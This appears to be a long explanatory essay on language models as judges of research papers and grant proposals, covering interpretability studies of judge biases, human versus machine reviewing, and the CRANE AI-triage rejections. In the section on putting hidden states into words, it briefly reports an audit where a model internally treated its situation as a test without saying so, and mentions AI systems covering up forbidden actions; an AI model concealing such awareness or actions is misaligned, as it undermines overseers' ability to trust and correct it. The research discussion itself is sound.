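If they are right, a judge might produce a "reject" because of how the question is presented on the form. An editor could check for this without access to the model's internals by asking for the verdict in two formats. The study is less helpful on the reasons for a verdict. The researchers found a signal in the shared evaluator that tracks the overall rating, much like a single number. An author couldn't learn from that signal whether the rating was low because of the sample, the budget or the address.

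### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge can also give the wrong verdict when its hidden states contain the information needed for a better one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers that includes a set in which the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one. On this set, the verdicts of 50 open judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. This figure averages over both orders of the answers to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Probes trained on the same judges' hidden states agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

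The probes might merely have learned how the benchmark works, since a rule that always picks the shorter answer gets 79.9% on it. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes, and agreement fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels got 50.7%. The gap between these last two figures, 17.9 points, is the better measure of what the hidden states contain beyond surface features, and it is still substantial.

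The probes' advantage was smaller on the other benchmarks of paired answers. Across all eight, including LLMBar, probes beat the judges' raw verdicts by 12 percentage points on average, but the gain almost disappeared where answer length predicted the human label poorly. Averaging the verdicts over both orders of the answers, which needs no access to hidden states, produced much of the improvement and did slightly better than the probes on two benchmarks.

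On two benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading its hidden states gave no advantage over using the score itself. This may be the most relevant result for journals and funders, because reviewers normally score papers one at a time too. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted the lack of advantage, since a judge that sees only one answer makes no comparison that position or length could distort. They note that earlier work did improve one-at-a-time scores by reading the hidden states in a different way, so the question remains open.

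They also intervened in 41 of the judges. Patching could flip a verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, while simple methods of reading off the verdict worked only from about 91%. Ablating a few attention heads reduced the preference for one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing the direction that represented length eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not change agreement with human labels. A venue that removed a bias in this way would therefore not necessarily have a more accurate judge.

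A common method ranks a model's parts by how much each adds directly to the final output. They found that its rankings correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects of removing the parts, because most of the influence on the biased verdicts was indirect, passing through later parts before reaching the output. If a vendor offered a journal a chart of "what mattered" made with such a method, the chart could identify the wrong parts.

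Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probe on human preferences, so it is in effect a new judge that uses the old one's hidden states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, build judges this way deliberately. They train probes on small models to predict the scores that a large model, DeepSeek-V3, gives to answers in mathematics and science for qualities such as logicality and fluency. They report that the probes come close to the large judge with much less computation. An author scored by such a probe would get numbers without a rationale.

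### From short answers to whole papers

All of these experiments used short texts, usually a question and one or two answers. A 10,000-word paper is about 13,000 tokens, and no published study yet seems to have looked inside a model while it reviews a complete paper. Models suitable for such a study already exist. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the smallest judge whose internals Xu and colleagues examined, and tested it on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It got a higher average score for review quality than systems built on a model with 397 billion parameters. Each point in its reviews cites entries in a log of what the system found in the paper. The log helps readers check the point, but it doesn't record the model's hidden states.

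The nearest substitute is a preliminary draft from finance, *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which tested whether a warning in a company's annual filing affects a model's advice to sell the shares. Liu and Liu wrote one specific risk disclosure for each of 12 companies, such as how close the firm was to breaching the terms of a loan. They measured the disclosure's influence by replacing it with neutral text of the same length, then padded the filing with unrelated material, from 2,000 tokens up to 128,000.

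In the shortest filings, the disclosure raised the probability of a "sell" by 3.2 percentage points in the main model, which has 9 billion parameters. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became indistinguishable from that of inserting neutral text. But when asked directly about the disclosure, the model still gave the right facts for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens. In larger models, the effect persisted at greater lengths. One with 27 billion parameters still shifted by 3.4 points at full length, down from 10.5, and current commercial reviewers may do better still.

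An editor who doubts a machine-written review might ask the model whether the paper reports a control group. On Liu and Liu's evidence, a correct answer with the page number wouldn't show that the model took the control group into account when it wrote the review.

They also looked inside the main model, with one tool that reads hidden states as words and another that detects concepts such as default or litigation. Both tools found the risk content at the disclosure itself in filings of every length, but not at the last token before the verdict, even in the short filings where the disclosure clearly affected the advice. The model seems to leave the information where it read it and retrieve it when needed. Patching supported this. Some of this model's layers keep a running summary of the text so far, and erasing the disclosure from that summary removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's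 influence, although other layers could still access the original passage.

This matters because Xu and colleagues recorded hidden states at the last token of the input. A funder that used their method on a long proposal might find nothing about the river basin at that position and wrongly conclude that the basin had not affected the judgement. The tools may have missed something, as Liu and Liu point out.

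Modern judges are also harder to inspect because they write pages of reasoning before they score. Xu and colleagues studied hidden states mostly in judges that gave a score straight away. When a model reasons first, the college's name might tip it towards a critical reading thousands of tokens before the score. By the end, the hidden state would mostly reflect the criticisms the model had already written. An investigator would have to look for the name's effect where it entered the reasoning, without knowing where that was.

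With closed models, finally, only the developer can run any of these experiments.

### Putting hidden states into words

A direction or a circuit is of little use to an editor unless someone can say what it represents. Researchers have tried to automate this interpretation. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states into many simpler *features*, then has a language model write a short explanation of each feature, such as "mentions of loan defaults". To test an explanation, another model reads it alongside excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit. The explanation gets a high score if these predictions are usually right.

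Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in one large public collection a rule could get most of the answers right without reading the explanations. The software that built the test had marked more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached 96.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and wrong examples), while the language models that read the explanations reached 83.8%. On 500 further features, a rule that was not given that number still scored 90.2%, against 84.4% for the language models.

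Chen did not find that the language models had used the shortcut, and removing it left the score of the one model tested about the same. The study also doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. In excerpts built without the shortcuts, a different model's predictions of a feature's activity had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual activity when it read that feature's explanation and 0.01 when it read another feature's, so the explanations do contain information. But a high score on the original test is poor evidence that a label is accurate, and an editor who sees a feature labelled "low-status institution" would need better evidence before telling an applicant about it.

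A newer method translates a whole hidden state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a hidden state into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies more when the rebuilt version is closer to the original. A description that leaves out something important should make the rebuilt version less accurate, so the descriptions should capture some of what the hidden state contains.

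However, nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or readable. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and could reveal details the model had inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. A similar description might reveal that a model judging an anonymous paper had inferred who wrote it. An intervention or a substitution test would then be needed to find out whether this changed the score.

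The large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain their models completely. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems with measurable progress, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed in December 2026, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and test tools that monitor a model's internal activity.

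Tools for seeing inside models keep improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way of reading concepts from a model's middle layers, though the publication's contents are meant to be treated like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The laboratories are mainly concerned with misconduct by AI systems, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Progress on that problem may not help much with the different question of whether a grant proposal deserved a 2 or a 4.

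### What an editor could find out today

An editor or funder with an open model and a specialist's help could already try something like this. The specialist takes 200 old proposals, swaps the institutions, records the hidden states for both versions and computes a direction for prestige, then reruns the flood-forecasting proposal with that direction subtracted. If the score rises from 2 to 4, while subtracting random directions of the same length leaves it at 2, the funder has a good reason to have a person review the proposal.

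The funder could have learned most of this more easily by changing the college's name and running the model again. Looking inside the model would be worth the extra effort mainly for cues that nobody can swap. For example, the proposal might reveal the applicants' standing through their modest equipment or their choice of a local river, and a direction learned from names might also respond to those hints. That is a reasonable hope, but it needs testing on real proposals.

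The specialist could also look for cases where the judge's hidden states conflict with its verdict, and send those to human reviewers first. This would make sense if the venue compares papers in pairs. For papers scored one at a time, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a benefit.

No current tool would give the applicants a reliable list of the considerations that produced their score of 2, with the weight of each. The funder could send them another model's description of the judging model's hidden state, which might well be informative. But that description would be a second rationale, and the applicants would have no better way to tell whether it was faithful than they had with the first.

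## Are human reviewers any easier to inspect?

If a person had given the flood-forecasting proposal its score of 2, the applicants wouldn't have a reliable list of what produced it either. A human reviewer fills in the same form as the model, in much the same sentences, and nobody records what went on in the reviewer's head. Some philosophers think this undermines much of the worry about opaque models.

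### The double-standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. People explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims. A panel member, for example, might say that the budget looked too thin for the fieldwork. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the "intentional stance". We accept such explanations even though they don't describe what happened in the brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a decision tool should give explanations of this kind too, and that rules requiring an account of its inner workings could go further than is necessary or helpful.

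They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine is deciding. But they allow a stricter standard for machines that could be far more accurate and fair than people.

The objection that a model's judgements are opaque also applies to peer review. Reviewers are usually anonymous, and panels deliberate in private. A reviewer who resents a rival can hide the resentment behind a criticism of the sample size, and the rival will probably never find out. If journals have accepted this for decades, it seems odd to reject a model because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its judgement.

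### How well people know their own reasons

Most reviewers are presumably honest, but they can't accurately report what influenced them if they don't know. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested this in much the same way as researchers now test model judges. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, so the cue acknowledgment rate was zero, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

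Another of their experiments is closer to reviewing. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other, with the same appearance, mannerisms and accent in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that the traits had lowered their opinion of the teacher, but in fact their opinion of the teacher had made the traits seem irritating. Similarly, a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion might judge its methods harshly as a result, and sincerely believe that the methods caused the dislike.

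Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, so they are right when the real cause is obvious. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study has been misread, because it concerns what caused people's decision process, not the process itself. People may therefore still be able to report how they decided, but that wouldn't help a rejected author who wants to know what caused the decision.

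Newer evidence is more favourable to people. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which participants chose between options with several attributes, as people do when they rent a home, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process that a computational model inferred from the choices. Accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Weighing originality against rigour is a similar task, so a reviewer might accurately describe how they traded off the official criteria and still not notice that an address had affected them.

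### The same paper, two committees

Human verdicts are also inconsistent. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as program chairs, revisited its results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with more papers and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). This time, each copy of a paper had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and none of them knew that another copy existed.

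| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row assumes that two committees each accept a share p of papers at random, in which case they disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% on average, which gives 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but in 2021 one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

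Many of these were close calls. The 2021 disagreement falls to 16% if decisions that a committee marked as borderline count as agreement with the neighbouring decision. Some authors also put more effort into defending the copy with the better reviews, which may have skewed the results. But the committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. One picked 29 for talks or special mention, the other picked 25, and only 3 were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues infer that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. If the same is true of grants, applicants to schemes with low success rates face more arbitrary decisions.

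Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The estimated variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the chairs corrected for leniency, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation (1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27)). An author who asks why a paper got a 5 rather than a 7 may have to accept that the reason was which reviewer it went to. Sampling a score from a model involves similar luck, but a venue can rerun a model cheaply, whereas NeurIPS had to increase its committee's workload by about 10% to get a second opinion on a tenth of its papers.

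### How the models compare

Machine reviews may now be better than human ones as feedback. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors before they submit to a journal. Former journal editors told them the human reviews were among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In one, it had the anonymised manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and machine reviews, using a list of relevant topics it had drawn up for each paper beforehand.

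*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) summarises a comparison of machine and human reviews. GPT-5.5 preferred the machine review every time. Three former editors, who didn't know that a model had written one review in each pair, chose the machine review in 26 of 30 judgements. The machine reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the manuscripts as the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. They kept their advantage when the researchers compared reviews of similar length or rewrote the human reviews in the model's style.

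Thirty judgements is a small sample, but if they were independent, the 95% interval for the editors' preference would run from about 70% to 95%, which still clearly favours the model. The result is harder to apply to decisions, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a journal or meets a particular standard. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

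Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, editors rated reviews by three models above the human ones on five of seven criteria. In the work behind *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a reviewing tool, scientists assessed individual criticisms, and GPT-5.2's full reviews matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

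Turner earlier proposed using AI for quality control and leaving judgements about novelty and feasibility to people. He now thinks this may have been too conservative where the aim is to improve a paper. But deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read, and he thinks an accountable person has to do that. His point is about who should have the authority to decide, so better machine reviews wouldn't refute it.

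Two recent studies tested verdicts directly. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and compared the scores with those of the original reviewers and panel members. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the applications in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The table gives averages for the best model, Gemma 3 27B, over four funding calls.

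| | Model with one person | One person with another |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model predicted a reviewer's ranking nearly as well as another reviewer did, but that is a low standard. Someone who used its scores to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

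These figures probably understate what a current system could do. The study used only small and medium-sized open models, because they had to run in a secure environment cut off from the internet, and the models saw only two sections of each application. But the comparison also favoured the model, because its score was an average over ten differently worded requests. The gap for panel members is hard to interpret, since they saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which may have brought those scores closer together.

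Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Each reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which 100 had been accepted for talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none scored the talks significantly higher than the posters. Human reviewers did rate the talks higher, with a median of 6.5 compared with 5.33 for the posters.

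The agreement between human reviewers' ratings and the conference's decisions is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks, because the ratings inform those decisions and were bound to agree with them to some extent. At NeurIPS in 2021, two human committees barely agreed on which papers deserved special treatment. The models may have failed to predict a distinction that a second group of people would also have failed to predict.

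### Could reliability replace explanation?

Perhaps nobody needs to see inside a judge that is usually right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this position for computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step of its justification. By that definition most computational science is opaque to everyone, but they argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if the process is reliable. They give four sources of evidence for reliability:

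- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what it should and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results survive changes in the assumptions
- the record of past successes and failures
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can yet explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, and clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. If an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately than a transparent one, more patients could die if doctors insist on the transparent one.

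Doctors can run those trials because they can count who recovers. To prove its judge reliable, a journal or funder would need a measure of correct decisions, and the available ones are poor. Planting errors in a paper, for example, tests only whether the judge can spot mistakes.

Agreement with human reviewers is easy to measure, but it shows only that a model predicts what people will say. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that two reviewers' scores correlate at about 0.50 after correction for leniency. A model that reproduced exactly the part reviewers agree on would correlate at √0.50, or about 0.71, with each of them. It would predict a reviewer's scores better than another reviewer could, but it would also reproduce every mistake they shared. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both picked papers by the number of references would be consistent without being correct.

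Citations are a more independent test, though a crude one. For the 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. They did find one for the rejected papers they could trace to other venues. They conclude that reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A venue might therefore find it easier to show that a model can reliably spot the weakest submissions than that it can reliably choose among the strongest. Thelwall and colleagues report that one funder, La Caixa, already uses models to find proposals unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check for mistakes.

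Some grant funders choose partly at random among proposals that pass a quality threshold. Such a funder could compare the later results of high-scoring and low-scoring winners. This would take years, and someone would still have to decide which results count. Poor results also wouldn't prove that a proposal was weak, since a good idea for a vaccine can fail because of unforeseeable side effects.

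Human review hasn't passed this test either, so its defenders must argue for it on grounds other than proven reliability.

### Can a person be questioned?

An editor can ask a reviewer what they meant, show them a table they missed and invite them to change their score. The experiments on self-knowledge suggest that the reviewer's account of why they reached their verdict may be wrong. But the editor can learn whether the reviewer has a good argument for it, which is a large part of what an author needs.

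People don't always change their minds when given the chance. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. Of those who responded, 48% said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and only 7% thought the other committee had been right. A model will also answer questions and revise its verdict, as often as it is asked. But an editor can hold a reviewer to a commitment in the next round, whereas a new run of a model may start with no record of the previous one.

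Sanctions are a clearer difference. Reviewers have a reason to take care because they could lose their place in the pool, whereas a model has no reputation to protect. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such incentives only because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines don't have those motives. This is a fair answer to the claim that sanctions make human verdicts better than a machine's, but it doesn't address the complaint of an author who has suffered from a bad verdict and wants someone to bear the consequences.

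In one respect, models are much easier to inspect than people. Swapping the college's name works as a test because a model has no memory of the first version unless someone supplies it. A human reviewer would remember, so the funder has to compare different reviewers, and even then it learns only how they behave on average, not how the person who gave the 2 would have behaved. It is therefore not unfair to ask for such tests only from models, since they can't be run on an individual human reviewer.

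In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill gives another reason for different standards. He accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but replies that people's inner workings are stable and similar from one person to the next, so we know roughly what to expect, while AI systems change quickly and differ from one another. Some of his examples concern machines that destroy humanity, which is remote from peer review, but he also worries about new and better-hidden forms of discrimination. Editors have long experience of rivalry, haste and deference to famous names among reviewers, but much less of how a newly released model goes wrong.

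### One reviewer for every paper

Human reviewers may share the same kinds of weakness, but they don't all dislike the same papers. In *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, Bryan Wilder argues that this variety would shrink if a single model reviewed everything. He imagines a borderline paper that needs two positive reviews out of three, where each human reviewer is equally likely to say yes or no. With three human reviewers, its chance of acceptance is 50%. If a model replaces one of them and the author knows the model will like the paper, only one of the two remaining people has to say yes, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If the model is sure to dislike it, both people have to say yes, and the chance falls to 25%.

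The gap matters more when authors resubmit. A paper with a 50% chance at each of four conferences has a 94% chance of getting in somewhere. If all four use the same model and it rates the paper poorly, cutting the chance at each to 25%, the overall chance falls to 68%. If the model alone decides and always rejects the paper, the chance is zero however many times the author resubmits.

Wilder expects ordinary researchers to notice what kinds of work the model rates highly and to choose their questions and methods accordingly. The people who train the model and write its prompts would gain more influence over a field than any reviewer has now. Comparing the model's verdicts with human ones before adopting it would not reveal this effect, because researchers would not yet have had a reason to adapt.

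Cortes and Lawrence made a related point about human committees years earlier. They wrote that if some decisions will be wrong anyway, variation may be good because it can prevent a particular type of paper from always being rejected. On this view, some of the inconsistency that the NeurIPS experiments found is worth keeping.

Human reviewers can share errors too, since whole fields follow fashions. If reviewers relied on the same chatbot, their judgements would become less varied even without a change in policy. A venue could try to restore some variety by using several models. The three models in the ICLR comparison gave different scores, with Gemini's the highest, but as a group they flagged missing comparisons with existing methods more often than people did. Adding a second company's model would give little protection against a tendency that all the models share.

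Wilder would therefore avoid using models in ways that push research towards one set of preferences, unless nearly everyone in the field shares them. Using the same model everywhere to check proofs does little harm, because hardly anyone wants to publish false ones, but using the same model everywhere to decide which questions are interesting could do a lot of harm.

### Which replies survive better models?

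Hill acknowledges that his reply would weaken if models changed less often and built up a long record under observation. Being able to question a reviewer would also matter less for judging correctness if the reviewer rarely made mistakes such as misreading a table. If a model finds more real errors than people do, a venue that refuses to use it lets errors through in order to keep reviewers who can be questioned, even though no one may ever question them.

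The argument about shared errors is stronger. Suppose each human panel wrongly rejects 20% of good proposals at random, while a model wrongly rejects only 5%, but always the same 5%. If each good proposal went to three different funders, human panels would reject just 0.8% of them all three times (0.2³). If all three funders relied on the model, it would reject the same 5% every time, and those might all be proposals of one unusual kind.

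Greater accuracy could in principle shrink that 5% to almost nothing where a proposal is simply right or wrong. But reviewers also disagree about significance, and later evidence may never settle those disagreements, so it isn't clear what greater accuracy would mean there. If a model got better at predicting the majority's taste, proposals that the majority dislikes would have even less chance.

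Someone also still needs to bear the consequences, since even a very accurate judge will sometimes be wrong about somebody's work. But a funder could meet that need without replacing the model if a person or institution had to answer for its verdicts.

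## Who answers for a decision that rested on a model's judgement?

CRANE, a cybersecurity network led by the University of Oxford, told applicants to a 2026 funding call that people would answer for the assessment. Its AI tool then rejected half the proposals. According to CRANE's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK’s cyber security research ecosystem*, the network has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's research councils. The case is a good test for theories about responsibility for machine decisions because CRANE had put its promises in writing and agreed within weeks to redo the review.

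### What CRANE told applicants

The call was for short projects, with awards of up to £50,000 from a total of about £580,000, enough for 11 awards of the maximum size. Each person could lead only one proposal and be a named investigator on at most two, so a rejected applicant could be named on at most one other proposal. In the call document, CRANE (2026) warned, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It also said that reviewers would be accountable within CRANE for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for a briefing the same month, CRANE (2026) said only that it might use AI in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations". The public web page for the call, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, did not mention AI in assessment but referred readers to the call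 document.

Applicants therefore had some notice. But "initial assessment" could mean sorting proposals by topic, checking their eligibility or rejecting half of them. A careful reader would probably still have expected human review, because the call document described a college of reviewers and a panel that would consider applications after review.

Neither of CRANE's assurances covered the applicants whom the tool rejected. The first was that reviewers were accountable for their reviews, but no one reviewed these proposals. The second was that the panel would make the final ranking, but the tool rejected these proposals at triage, before the ranking. If the panel formally approved the tool's list, it did so even though, as Times Higher Education reported, no person had seen the rejected proposals.

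UKRI had stricter rules for its own reviewers. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, as it stood in July 2026, forbade reviewers and panellists to use generative AI for anything except polishing the language of their reviews. They could not enter any part of an application into a model or ask a model to summarise or evaluate it. UKRI wrote the policy for its own funding opportunities, so it is unclear whether the policy bound a network that passes on UKRI's money. CRANE had, however, promised process norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice".

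The sanctions in that policy apply only to individuals and their projects. If UKRI upheld a misconduct complaint against a reviewer who had put one proposal through a chatbot, it could bar that person indefinitely from reviewing. The policy has no similar penalty for an organisation that puts every proposal in a call through one, although EPSRC presumably has other powers over the networks it funds.

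In September 2026, the month of the rejections, UKRI announced changes to its grant assessment that include testing triage by its own staff. Salmon lists AI-assisted assessment among the eight measures and quotes UKRI's commitment to "maintaining the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions". The commitment doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. Someone who writes the criteria for a triage tool, or ranks the proposals that pass it, also exercises human judgement.

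Responsibility would be easier to divide up with facts such as what kind of model the tool used, who chose it, who wrote its instructions and whether anyone had tried it on old proposals. CRANE gave none of this information in the call document or the slides, and it did not promise rejected applicants any feedback or describe a way to appeal. It did promise to keep a record of the decision-making process until 2030. If that record includes the tool's inputs and outputs, somebody could still find out a good deal about what happened.

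### The second review

Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that by early October CRANE had agreed to redo the review for all applications, not only the rejected ones. The new review had not yet taken place. It would tighten the schedule for everyone in the call, because projects were due to start between October and December and finish by June 2027. Applicants whose proposals had passed the triage would also have to compete against a larger field.

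How many of the rejections a second review should overturn depends on how good the tool was. The best public evidence on language models comes from Thelwall and colleagues, whose best model had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the average of the reviewers' scores. Suppose a funder rejects the half of its proposals that such a model scores lowest. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.26 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.27, and the share of rejected proposals that reviewers would have put in their top half is

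0.5 − arcsin(0.27) ÷ π ≈ 41%

Coin tosses would give 50%. On the same assumptions, the funder would also lose about 31% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. CRANE's tool may have been much better, since Thelwall and colleagues used small and medium-sized models that saw only parts of each application. Their paper appeared after CRANE was due to announce its results, and they knew of no earlier published research on how accurately language models score contemporary grant applications. Unless CRANE had run its own tests, it had little basis for trusting the tool to reject proposals.

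Thelwall and colleagues still think model scores might help a funder find the weakest proposals and reject them quickly. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already does this, with three algorithms trained on past applications. In one round, described in *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers checked those and returned 46 (38%) to the competition.

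Without that check, 46 more applicants would have lost their chance of specialist review, but few of them would have lost a grant. Only 34 of the 638 proposals that went on to specialist review got funding, about 5%, so even at the average rate only two or three of the 46 would have succeeded. That figure would be a weaker defence of fully automatic triage for CRANE's tool, which rejected half of proposals, than for La Caixa's algorithms, which flagged 17%. Rejecting half the field requires many decisions about proposals near the middle.

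### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. One is the problem of many hands, a phrase she took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a harmful result, it may be impossible to find one person whose contribution was large enough and faulty enough to deserve the blame. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a combination of software errors, poor safety design and inadequate responses to early reports.

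A triage tool also involves many people and organisations. A company trains the model without seeing the funding call, and perhaps another builds a product around it. Somebody at the funder writes the criteria, somebody else picks the threshold, a panel accepts the shortened list without seeing the rejected proposals, and a research council pays for the process. Each of them can truthfully say that the rejection of a particular proposal depended mostly on the others.

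The CRANE network states on its website that its lead and four co-leads, professors at five universities, "are accountable for CRANE", so anyone with questions can start with them. But Nissenbaum's problem of many hands remains inside the organisation, where it may be hard to establish who should have noticed that the triage left half the applicants without a reviewer.

On Bovens's definition, the leaders are accountable only if some forum can question them and impose consequences. CRANE's slides list a community advisory board and an independent steering group under the heading of advice and accountability. The steering group's outside members include a government scientific adviser, who chairs it, and a portfolio manager from EPSRC. All five leaders are listed under both bodies, perhaps only because they attend the meetings. According to Times Higher Education, a backlash from academics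 led to the second review.

A backlash can seriously damage an organisation's reputation, but it is an unreliable way to hold the organisation to account. In this case, half the applicants had lost out, they worked in a field with strong opinions about automated systems, and a higher-education magazine took up the story. If the tool had rejected only one proposal in twenty, the few applicants affected might never have learned that it had rejected others too.

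Another of Nissenbaum's barriers is the habit of blaming the computer. A phrase like "AI rejected the proposals" makes this easier, because it leaves out the people who decided to treat the tool's output as final.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn pose a deeper problem than the problem of many hands. He reasons, roughly, that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator has that control. A machine that learns may follow rules that no person wrote and that its makers cannot predict. If nobody has enough control over what it does, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias concludes that society must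 either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

Part of this applies well to a language model used as a judge. Nobody at a funder could have predicted exactly which proposals the model would reject, and, as discussed earlier, it may be impossible to explain afterwards why it rejected them.

But the people who deploy a model choose what happens to its verdicts. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson responds to arguments like Matthias's by saying that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, not on the complexity of the technology. People can refuse to accept a machine for which nobody takes responsibility. In CRANE's case, somebody chose to use the tool and to reject proposals solely on its verdicts. That person could know that some verdicts would be wrong without being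 able to predict which ones.

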